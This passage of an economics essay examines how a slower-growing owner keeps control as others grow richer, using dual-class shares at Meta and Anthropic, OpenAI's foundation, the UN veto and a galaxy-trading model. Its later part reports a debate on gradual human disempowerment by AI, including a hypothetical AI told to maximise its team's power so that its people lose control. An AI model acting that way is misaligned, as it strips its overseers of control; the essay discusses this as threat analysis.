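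A pre-emption right is also useful when a firm sells shares too cheaply. If the new shares cost $5, each of the 200 shares would be worth $7.50 afterwards, and A would lose $50. With the right, A could buy 20 new shares for $100 and lose nothing. If A had no cash, it could sell the right for about $50, provided the rules allowed that. The sale would protect A's wealth but not its share of the votes.

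Dilution accounts for most of the recent fall in the stakes of Anthropic's founders. The company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the offering reduced chief executive Dario Amodei's stake from 3.6 to 3.2 percent of the main class of shares. He sold only about 1.4 percent of his holding, which alone would have reduced his stake to 3.55 percent. The rest of the fall came from the issue of new shares. At the offer price, his remaining shares were worth nearly $20 billion.

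### Extra votes for founders

Founders who expect dilution can arrange for their votes to shrink more slowly than their stakes, or not at all. The usual method is to create two classes of shares. Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten, as PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* explains. If a founder owns a fraction s of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares, then

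founder's part of the votes = 10s / (10s + 1 − s)

This is more than half whenever s is above 1/11, or 9.1 percent.

Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026. Class B therefore made up 13.5 percent of the shares but carried 60.9 percent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls nearly all of the Class B votes. In PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, investors who want one vote per share put his portion of all votes at more than 61 percent.

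Reportedly, 84 percent of Meta's outside shareholders supported equal votes per share in 2024, but Zuckerberg could block the change with his Class B shares. Outside investors' proposals failed again at the 2026 meeting, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026).

Ten-vote shares slow dilution but don't prevent it. If Meta increased its Class A shares by 56 percent, or 1,228 million, its ten-vote Class B shares would fall to half of the votes. Class B shares turn into one-vote Class A shares when an owner sells them, so Zuckerberg would lose control if he sold all but a tiny stake.

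Anthropic's founders can keep control even if their share of the company falls. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single "Class F" share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It earns no money but always carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. If most of them can't agree, the share follows the public shareholders' votes.

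The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic wealth. A founder who did that would go from 3.2 to about 0.6 percent of the Class A shares and still have one of the seven votes on Class F. This is close to what A would want, because control would not depend on saving at all. But according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F share without paying for it.

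Investors often accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The extra votes may not have caused this, since founders of promising companies can demand better terms when investors are competing to get in.

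### Directors chosen by a foundation or a trust

OpenAI and Anthropic also give power over their boards to bodies that are supposed to serve the public. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business through special "Class N" shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI about its restructuring, says the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, while it holds those shares.

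The company also needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission, sell most of its business, or issue almost any new shares that could vote on directors. Without that last requirement, the company could issue enough voting shares to outvote the Foundation. A Foundation committee can block the release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security.

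Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the OpenAI Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake in OpenAI and still control the board. She sees this as a problem because outside investors would carry the financial risk, but it would be ideal for an owner who wants to sell shares to pay for consumption without losing control.

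EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more at the end of 2025. It gets the extra shares if OpenAI's value reaches a certain level, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, though OpenAI hadn't said how many. Unlike a pre-emption right, this doesn't require the Foundation to have large savings each time OpenAI issues new shares.

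According to *The OpenAI governance transition*, dilution had reportedly cut the nonprofit's share of the profits to 2 percent before the restructuring. If that figure is right, the restructuring greatly increased the nonprofit's financial claim. Its legal control probably helped, because OpenAI couldn't restructure without the nonprofit's consent.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake at all. It holds one "Class T" share, which elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' Class F share controls the election of the other three. Amazon and Google each have stakes worth more than $100 billion, but they hold mostly non-voting shares. (Anthropic calls these Class N as well, although they do the opposite of OpenAI's.)

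The Trust has five seats, one of them empty in October 2026, and its share has no expiry date. At first, it could elect only one of five directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The Trust will still choose most of the board once the founders' share is gone. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace them all in one election (The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2026).

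It's less clear who can overrule the Trust. In June, Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that a large enough majority of investors could abolish it. The public filing in October described new share classes, and Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees' votes on such matters come from special shares and depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, so an employee can gain votes by promising to give wealth away.

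### What the arrangements have in common

Anthropic's Class F share, OpenAI's Class N shares and the old House of Lords all gave people votes that didn't depend on their wealth. Such votes protect their holders from being outspent, but the holders can still be outvoted. Landowners had a majority in the Lords but lost to a majority in the Commons. If A has one of seven votes over Class F, it needs three of the other six to agree, whatever its wealth.

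Countries with a veto can more easily keep their power as others grow, because they don't need a majority to block a decision. Britain got a permanent veto in the United Nations Security Council in 1945 and still has the same veto today, though its share of world output has fallen to roughly a third of what it was. Other members can't legally remove the veto without Britain's consent. By contrast, votes at the International Monetary Fund depend mainly on how much each country contributes. The 1944 plan gave Britain about 15 percent of the contributions, and it now has about 4 percent of the votes.

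But a veto can only block decisions. Britain's veto on the Security Council didn't save the empire or make the United States support the pound. A veto is also safest when its holder rarely uses it. The Lords provoked the Parliament Act by rejecting a budget. Britain hasn't cast a Security Council veto since 1989.

A claim fixed as a percentage grows with the asset it covers, without the owner saving more. The oil dealer Calouste Gulbenkian kept 5 percent of the company that developed Iraq's oil, alongside far larger partners. A could ask for 5 percent of the output from a new mine instead of a fixed yearly payment. The claim covers only that mine, though, so A's share of total wealth still falls if B invests in something that grows faster.

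Most of those who got these terms did so while others still needed them. Britain helped design the United Nations as a victor in the Second World War, and Anthropic's founders wrote their terms when investors were eager to buy. Britain would be unlikely to get a permanent veto if countries founded the Security Council today. A should negotiate early for the same reason.

### When the richer side can change the rules

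All these arrangements work only if courts, governments and managers enforce them, and B may come to influence all three. A share with 50.1 percent of the votes gives its owner no control if a judge won't recognize it or a legislature abolishes it. The evidence on campaign money suggests that buying a new law is difficult, but B would have decades to try.

Milder examples already exist. In 2025 Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, made it harder for shareholders to sue controlling owners, after some companies had moved to other states and others had threatened to. This weakened small shareholders' protection, though no one broke a law or ignored a court. OpenAI has to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it weakens the Foundation's control, but the notice protects that control only if the attorney general then objects.

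A richer party can also get around an arrangement without changing the law. Gioino describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to stop sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts followed, seven American states sold pension investments worth almost $1 billion, and Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the following months, though not necessarily for that reason alone.

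Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream. It later spun off its whole ice cream business. Fried concludes that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Their power had lasted two decades, but mostly because they hadn't used it in a way that cost Unilever much.

Fried thinks the Trust would be safer if investors could abolish it, because it would then avoid decisions that upset them too much. That might preserve the Trust, but the Trust would have little control over expensive decisions. A veto gives its holder far less power than the contract suggests if the holder can keep it only by never blocking anything the other party badly wants.

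Rules last longer when the strongest party relies on them too. The United States also has a Security Council veto, so it has a reason to respect Britain's. If B controls some of its own companies through special shares, a court ruling that such shares are worthless would hurt B as well. But B could try to get an exception for itself, and once it owned its companies outright, it would no longer need the rule.

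### What changes when nobody needs people

In these cases, richer parties usually needed other people's cooperation to get their way, and those people sometimes refused. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. But Gioino reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision. The directors who had worried most about safety then lost their seats.

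If obedient machines had replaced the employees, the board might have won. Machines can't resign, so legal control of the company could have been enough. Special voting shares would then be more powerful than they are today, provided the machines obeyed whoever legally controlled them. If the machines had obeyed Altman instead, the board would have had no staff to side with it and would have had to ask a court or the police to enforce its decision.

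Britain was also useful to the countries that overtook it. American bombers flew from British airfields in the Second World War, and during the Cold War the United States wanted British troops and bases in case of a war with the Soviet Union. B wouldn't need A's soldiers if it had machines to fight for it. It might still want A's territory, but it could perhaps take that instead of asking to use it. Nuclear deterrence depends less on being useful, so it should apply better to A's case, as long as A is a state and its weapons can survive an attack.

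Landowners resemble A more closely, because their income came from what they owned rather than from their work. They kept much of their property under governments elected mostly by poorer voters. This is encouraging for A, but many of those voters owned something themselves or hoped to, and seizing estates would have frightened the businesses that employed those voters. An automated economy wouldn't need workers to be confident that property is safe, but it would still need investors to be, unless a few owners like B did nearly all the investing.

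Founders may find it harder to get new terms of this kind once AI systems can run a company as well as they can. Anthropic justified Class F in its filing by calling its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," and investors would then have less reason to accept that argument. Founders who already have special shares would keep them, but an owner who waits until their skills are worthless will have only money to bargain with.

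The speed of the change matters too. Britain's share of world output took 138 years to fall by just over two thirds, which left time to negotiate treaties, join alliances and give up colonies one by one. A's share falls that far in less than 16 years. A would have about one part in 10,000 of the wealth after 79 years, the time between Britain's first reform act and the Parliament Act.

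## How small a share is enough?

In year 40 A is 268 times richer than at the start but owns 1.4 percent of the world's wealth. That can be enough for A to live very well, but not to decide how the world uses most of its resources. Whether A can afford to be safe from B depends on how the cost of protection grows.

### What more wealth is worth to A

Suppose A only wants to keep living as it did in year 0, when it spent 15 a year. At a return of 30 percent, 50 units of capital will pay for that indefinitely. Those 50 units are half of A's wealth in year 0, but in year 20 they are 3 percent of A's wealth and 0.3 percent of everyone's. If rents rise, 50 units might not be enough unless A bought its land early.

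Few people want exactly the same things however rich they get. More often, each addition to their wealth is still welcome but matters less than the last, which economists call diminishing returns. Logarithmic utility, used earlier for bargaining, is one version of this. Other wants are linear, so twice the resources are worth twice as much. Someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible might value resources this way, because to them the second billion lives matter as much as the first.

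| What A wants | How A's position changes from year 0 to year 20 |
|---|---|
| A fixed amount that it already has | No change |
| Comfort, with logarithmic utility | A gains ln 16.4, or about 2.8, the equivalent of four doublings |
| As much as possible of something people can keep producing | A can have 16 times as much |
| As large a part as possible of a fixed total | A loses 79 percent |

The last two rows both describe linear wants. They differ because factories can keep making robots, but the number of reachable galaxies is fixed. If the owners divide the galaxies according to wealth, A's share falls from 50 percent to 10.5 percent. An owner who cares about its fraction of the future then loses 79 percent of what it valued, while an owner who cares about comfort is better off than ever.

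Even if A cared only about comfort, A would prefer a larger share. If A and B split the wealth of year 20 equally, A would have 7,790 instead of 1,640, which would raise A's logarithmic utility by another 1.6. But that is only slightly more than half of what A has already gained from growth.

A's wants might also change as it gets richer. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes the usual argument for expecting this. Most people want comfort for themselves and care a little about the wider world. Once they have plenty of comfort, an extra dollar does more for their other aims, so we should expect very rich people to spend most of their money on those aims.

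For example, suppose A values spending c on comfort at 100 × ln(c), and values each unit spent on creating happy lives at 1. An extra unit spent on comfort is then worth 100/c, which is more than 1 until c reaches 100. So A spends only on comfort up to 100 a year, and puts everything above that into creating lives. In year 0 A's whole budget of 15 goes on comfort. In year 20 A spends 59 percent of its budget on creating lives, and in year 40 it spends 98 percent. A seemed easy to satisfy when its budget was small, but it always wants more because every extra unit above 100 is worth the same to it.

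The evidence that people behave this way is weak. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their wealth, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that. Selfish wants can be linear too. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect as many galaxies as they can. And if someone wants grander art than another person has, no fixed amount will be enough.

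### Is it a loss if everyone still lives well?

Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment would be terrible even if living standards held up. In their scenario, the economy could end up devoting nearly everything to vast computing projects that serve no human purpose. They call this "an enormous loss of human potential" because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they chose. That makes sense if people value resources in proportion to how much they have, but much less if they mainly want comfort.

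In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies that capital income would still go to people, so the danger is that a few of them end up with most of the power. He adds that even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new AI systems could push their pay down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax whatever was left. He guesses that extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though AI is aligned.

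The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the problem wouldn't permanently ruin humanity's prospects if each AI system faithfully serves its user. Everyone's AI could copy the strategies that worked for others, so he expects people to keep roughly the share of resources they started with, but only to the extent that they want to save rather than consume. His argument therefore doesn't protect A, and he accepts that power might end up very unequally divided.

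The paper's authors gave several answers in the same online discussions. One was that people who live on capital depend more on the state to enforce property rights. Davidson objected that property already depends completely on the state. A co-author replied that someone who loses their savings today can still earn wages, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

The paper also expresses doubt that legal ownership guarantees control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a war to keep his, and Parliament had him executed. Owners would probably notice too, but that may not be enough for them to keep control.

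They also disagree with Greenblatt about whom AI will serve. They expect many systems to serve companies and governments as institutions, and think chief executives and prime ministers already follow their institutions' interests more than they direct them. Greenblatt thinks shareholders and politicians would ask their AI advisers whether they would lose their power under a proposed arrangement, and would reject it if the answer was yes.

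Another dispute is about competition. One co-author imagines two teams of people and AI systems. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The co-author predicts that the team without this restriction will win, and that its people will no longer be in charge. Greenblatt answers that an obedient AI could compete just as hard and still let its owners decide how to use the winnings, and that keeping the owners alive would take very few resources. Making the AI trustworthy might delay a team by a month or so, but he expects this setback to happen only once, and thinks the co-author expects it to continue forever.

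A co-author also compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest and have a few loyal human advisers. The advisers can foresee the danger, but companies keep bidding for the land and governments keep taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and they go broke paying rent. A is in a similar position if it doesn't own its land, even if it has obedient AI.

Most of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether states will go on protecting property and how much it costs to keep people in charge. But whether relative disempowerment would be a catastrophe is also a question of values. Two people who agree that A will live in luxury while B controls 98.6 percent of everything could still disagree about whether A has lost anything important. The answer depends partly on what A thinks of B's plans. Suppose A cares only about how the world uses its resources,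 and thinks B's uses are half as valuable as its own. To A, the world is then worth 75 percent of the maximum in year 0 (50 percent plus half of the other 50) and 55 percent in year 20, so A has lost about a quarter of what it valued instead of 79 percent. If A thought B's uses were just as good as its own, it would have lost nothing.

### Trading galaxies for safety

Owners who want different things can often each get most of what they want. Forethought imagines a group with ordinary ideas of a good life taking the Milky Way, while utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible take every other reachable galaxy. Each group could get nearly everything it hoped for, even if one started out much smaller than the other.

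Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, including the Milky Way, and A and B divide them in proportion to their wealth in year 20. A gets the Milky Way and 104 others, and B gets 895. B wants as many galaxies as possible and doesn't care which. A cares mostly about the Milky Way, and scores its prospects out of 100, with up to 90 points for the chance that the Milky Way stays safe and up to 10 for A's fraction of all the galaxies.

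Without help, A has a 60 percent chance of keeping the Milky Way safe from attack. B offers to help defend it in return for 100 of A's distant galaxies. B's help would raise the chance to 95 percent.

| | Without the deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| A's galaxies | 105 | 5 |
| Chance that the Milky Way stays safe | 60% | 95% |
| A's score | 55 | 86 |
| B's galaxies | 895 | 995 |

A's share of the galaxies falls from 10.5 percent to 0.5 percent, but A is much happier. It would have given up all 104 distant galaxies to become just over one percentage point safer. B gets 11 percent more galaxies, so the deal is still worthwhile for B if protecting A uses up several of them.

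If A also wanted as many galaxies as possible, it would refuse to give up 100 of its 105. Forethought expects little gain from trade between owners who both have linear wants, unless one use of resources can satisfy both. An owner who wants bliss and an owner who wants wisdom might create a society with plenty of both. But two owners who each want the universe to worship a different god would gain little from trade, even though their aims look similar.

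Owners can also trade because one is more patient than the other. If A is less patient, it might sell its claims on distant galaxies for things it can enjoy now, and B would gladly buy them. Forethought thinks future AI could make such deals easier by finding them, negotiating them cheaply and writing contracts that nobody can break.

The price of A's distant galaxies depends on when A sells them. In the earlier example, where A values both comfort and happy lives, an extra unit spent on comfort in year 0 is worth almost seven times as much to A as one spent on lives, so A would sell the galaxies for a low price. From about year 14, A has all the comfort it wants to buy and would ask for a much higher price. Forethought makes the same point about Nash bargaining, where people are easier to satisfy before they are very rich.

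So B has a reason to settle early, as A does. But A could regret selling everything in year 0 if it later wanted to fill galaxies with happy lives. It would be safer for A to keep a few distant galaxies it has no use for yet.

The agreement should also say what A is free to do in the territory it keeps. Forethought warns that a majority making collective decisions could ban things that only a minority values. If votes were proportional to wealth, B could let A keep the Milky Way and still outlaw the way A wanted to live there.

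### How threats spoil the bargain

In the example, the danger to the Milky Way came from someone other than B. If B itself were threatening to attack, the same deal would be extortion. A would still accept it, but without B's threat, A would be just as safe and would keep its 100 galaxies.

This loss lowers A's score by only one point, because A doesn't care much about distant galaxies. A has more to fear from what B might demand next. Once A has nothing left to offer except its home, B can threaten what A values most.

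B could also threaten something other than A's property. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who does. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob pays her. If he pays, she spends his money on things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably prefer that Alice didn't exist.

If people sometimes carry out such threats, a small share of resources spent on harm could outweigh the good done with a much larger share. Suppose A thinks that a unit of resources spent on cruelty does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If owners spent 1 percent of the world's resources carrying out threats, they would cancel out all the good done with the other 99 percent. Owners who refuse to make threats are also at a disadvantage, because they can lose resources to extortion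 but can't gain any from it.

Forethought isn't sure that owners could agree on a stable legal system that prevents threats, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem in depth. A would need such a system more than most owners, because its planned trade would leave it with very little bargaining power.

### What it costs to hold B to the deal

A contented owner still has to make sure that B honours the deal, which B may have no reason to do once it is much stronger. Unbreakable contracts would help, but any machines that enforce them have to be strong enough to resist B.

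Giving up most of its galaxies makes A a less attractive target. Before the deal, B could gain up to 105 galaxies by conquering A, which would make its holdings 12 percent larger. Afterwards, it could gain only 5, or about half a percent. But B always wants more, so it will still attack if taking those 5 galaxies would use up less than they are worth. A has to keep enough to make B use up more than it would gain.

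How much A must hold back from consumption depends on what determines the cost of protection. Suppose A keeps reinvesting half of its return and pays for protection out of the 15 percent of its wealth that it would otherwise consume each year.

Defence could cost A a fixed 46 a year, however rich B becomes. The cost could instead depend on A's own wealth, if A needs only enough defence to make conquest unprofitable. In the earlier example, A had to put a sixth of its wealth into defences that earn nothing. Or the cost could rise with B's wealth, as it would if B spent 1 percent of its wealth on attack each year and A had to spend a third of that amount on defence.

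| Year | Part of A's budget, if the cost is fixed | If it depends on A's wealth | If it depends on B's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 33% | 6% |
| 20 | 19% | 33% | 19% |
| 30 | 5% | 33% | 55% |
| 40 | 1% | 33% | 161% |

A very small share of the world's wealth is enough for both safety and comfort, whether the cost is fixed or depends on A's own wealth. If the cost is fixed, the early years are the hardest. A has to give up three quarters of its consumption in year 10, but by year 40 the expense barely affects its consumption, even though its share has fallen to 1.4 percent. If the cost depends on A's own wealth, A can indefinitely consume two thirds of what it would like to.

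If the cost depends on B's wealth, protection still takes A's whole budget by about year 36 at these rates, as before. A seems safest in year 10, when protection takes only 6 percent of its budget, so an owner who looked only at that year's figures might wrongly conclude that it could afford to consume heavily forever.

A could prevent this only by growing as fast as B. If it started in year 10, it could spend just 2 percent of its wealth each year, or about 8. Protection would cost 4, leaving 4 to consume instead of the 61 A had planned to spend. If A waited until year 17, protection alone would cost more than 2 percent of its wealth, and A could no longer keep up even if it consumed nothing.

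A could stay protected without such a sacrifice if defence became more efficient. If the amount of defence needed to stop each unit of attack fell by about a tenth each year from year 20, protection would stay at 19 percent of A's budget. A could then keep consuming most of its budget as its share shrank, but only while defence kept improving at that rate.
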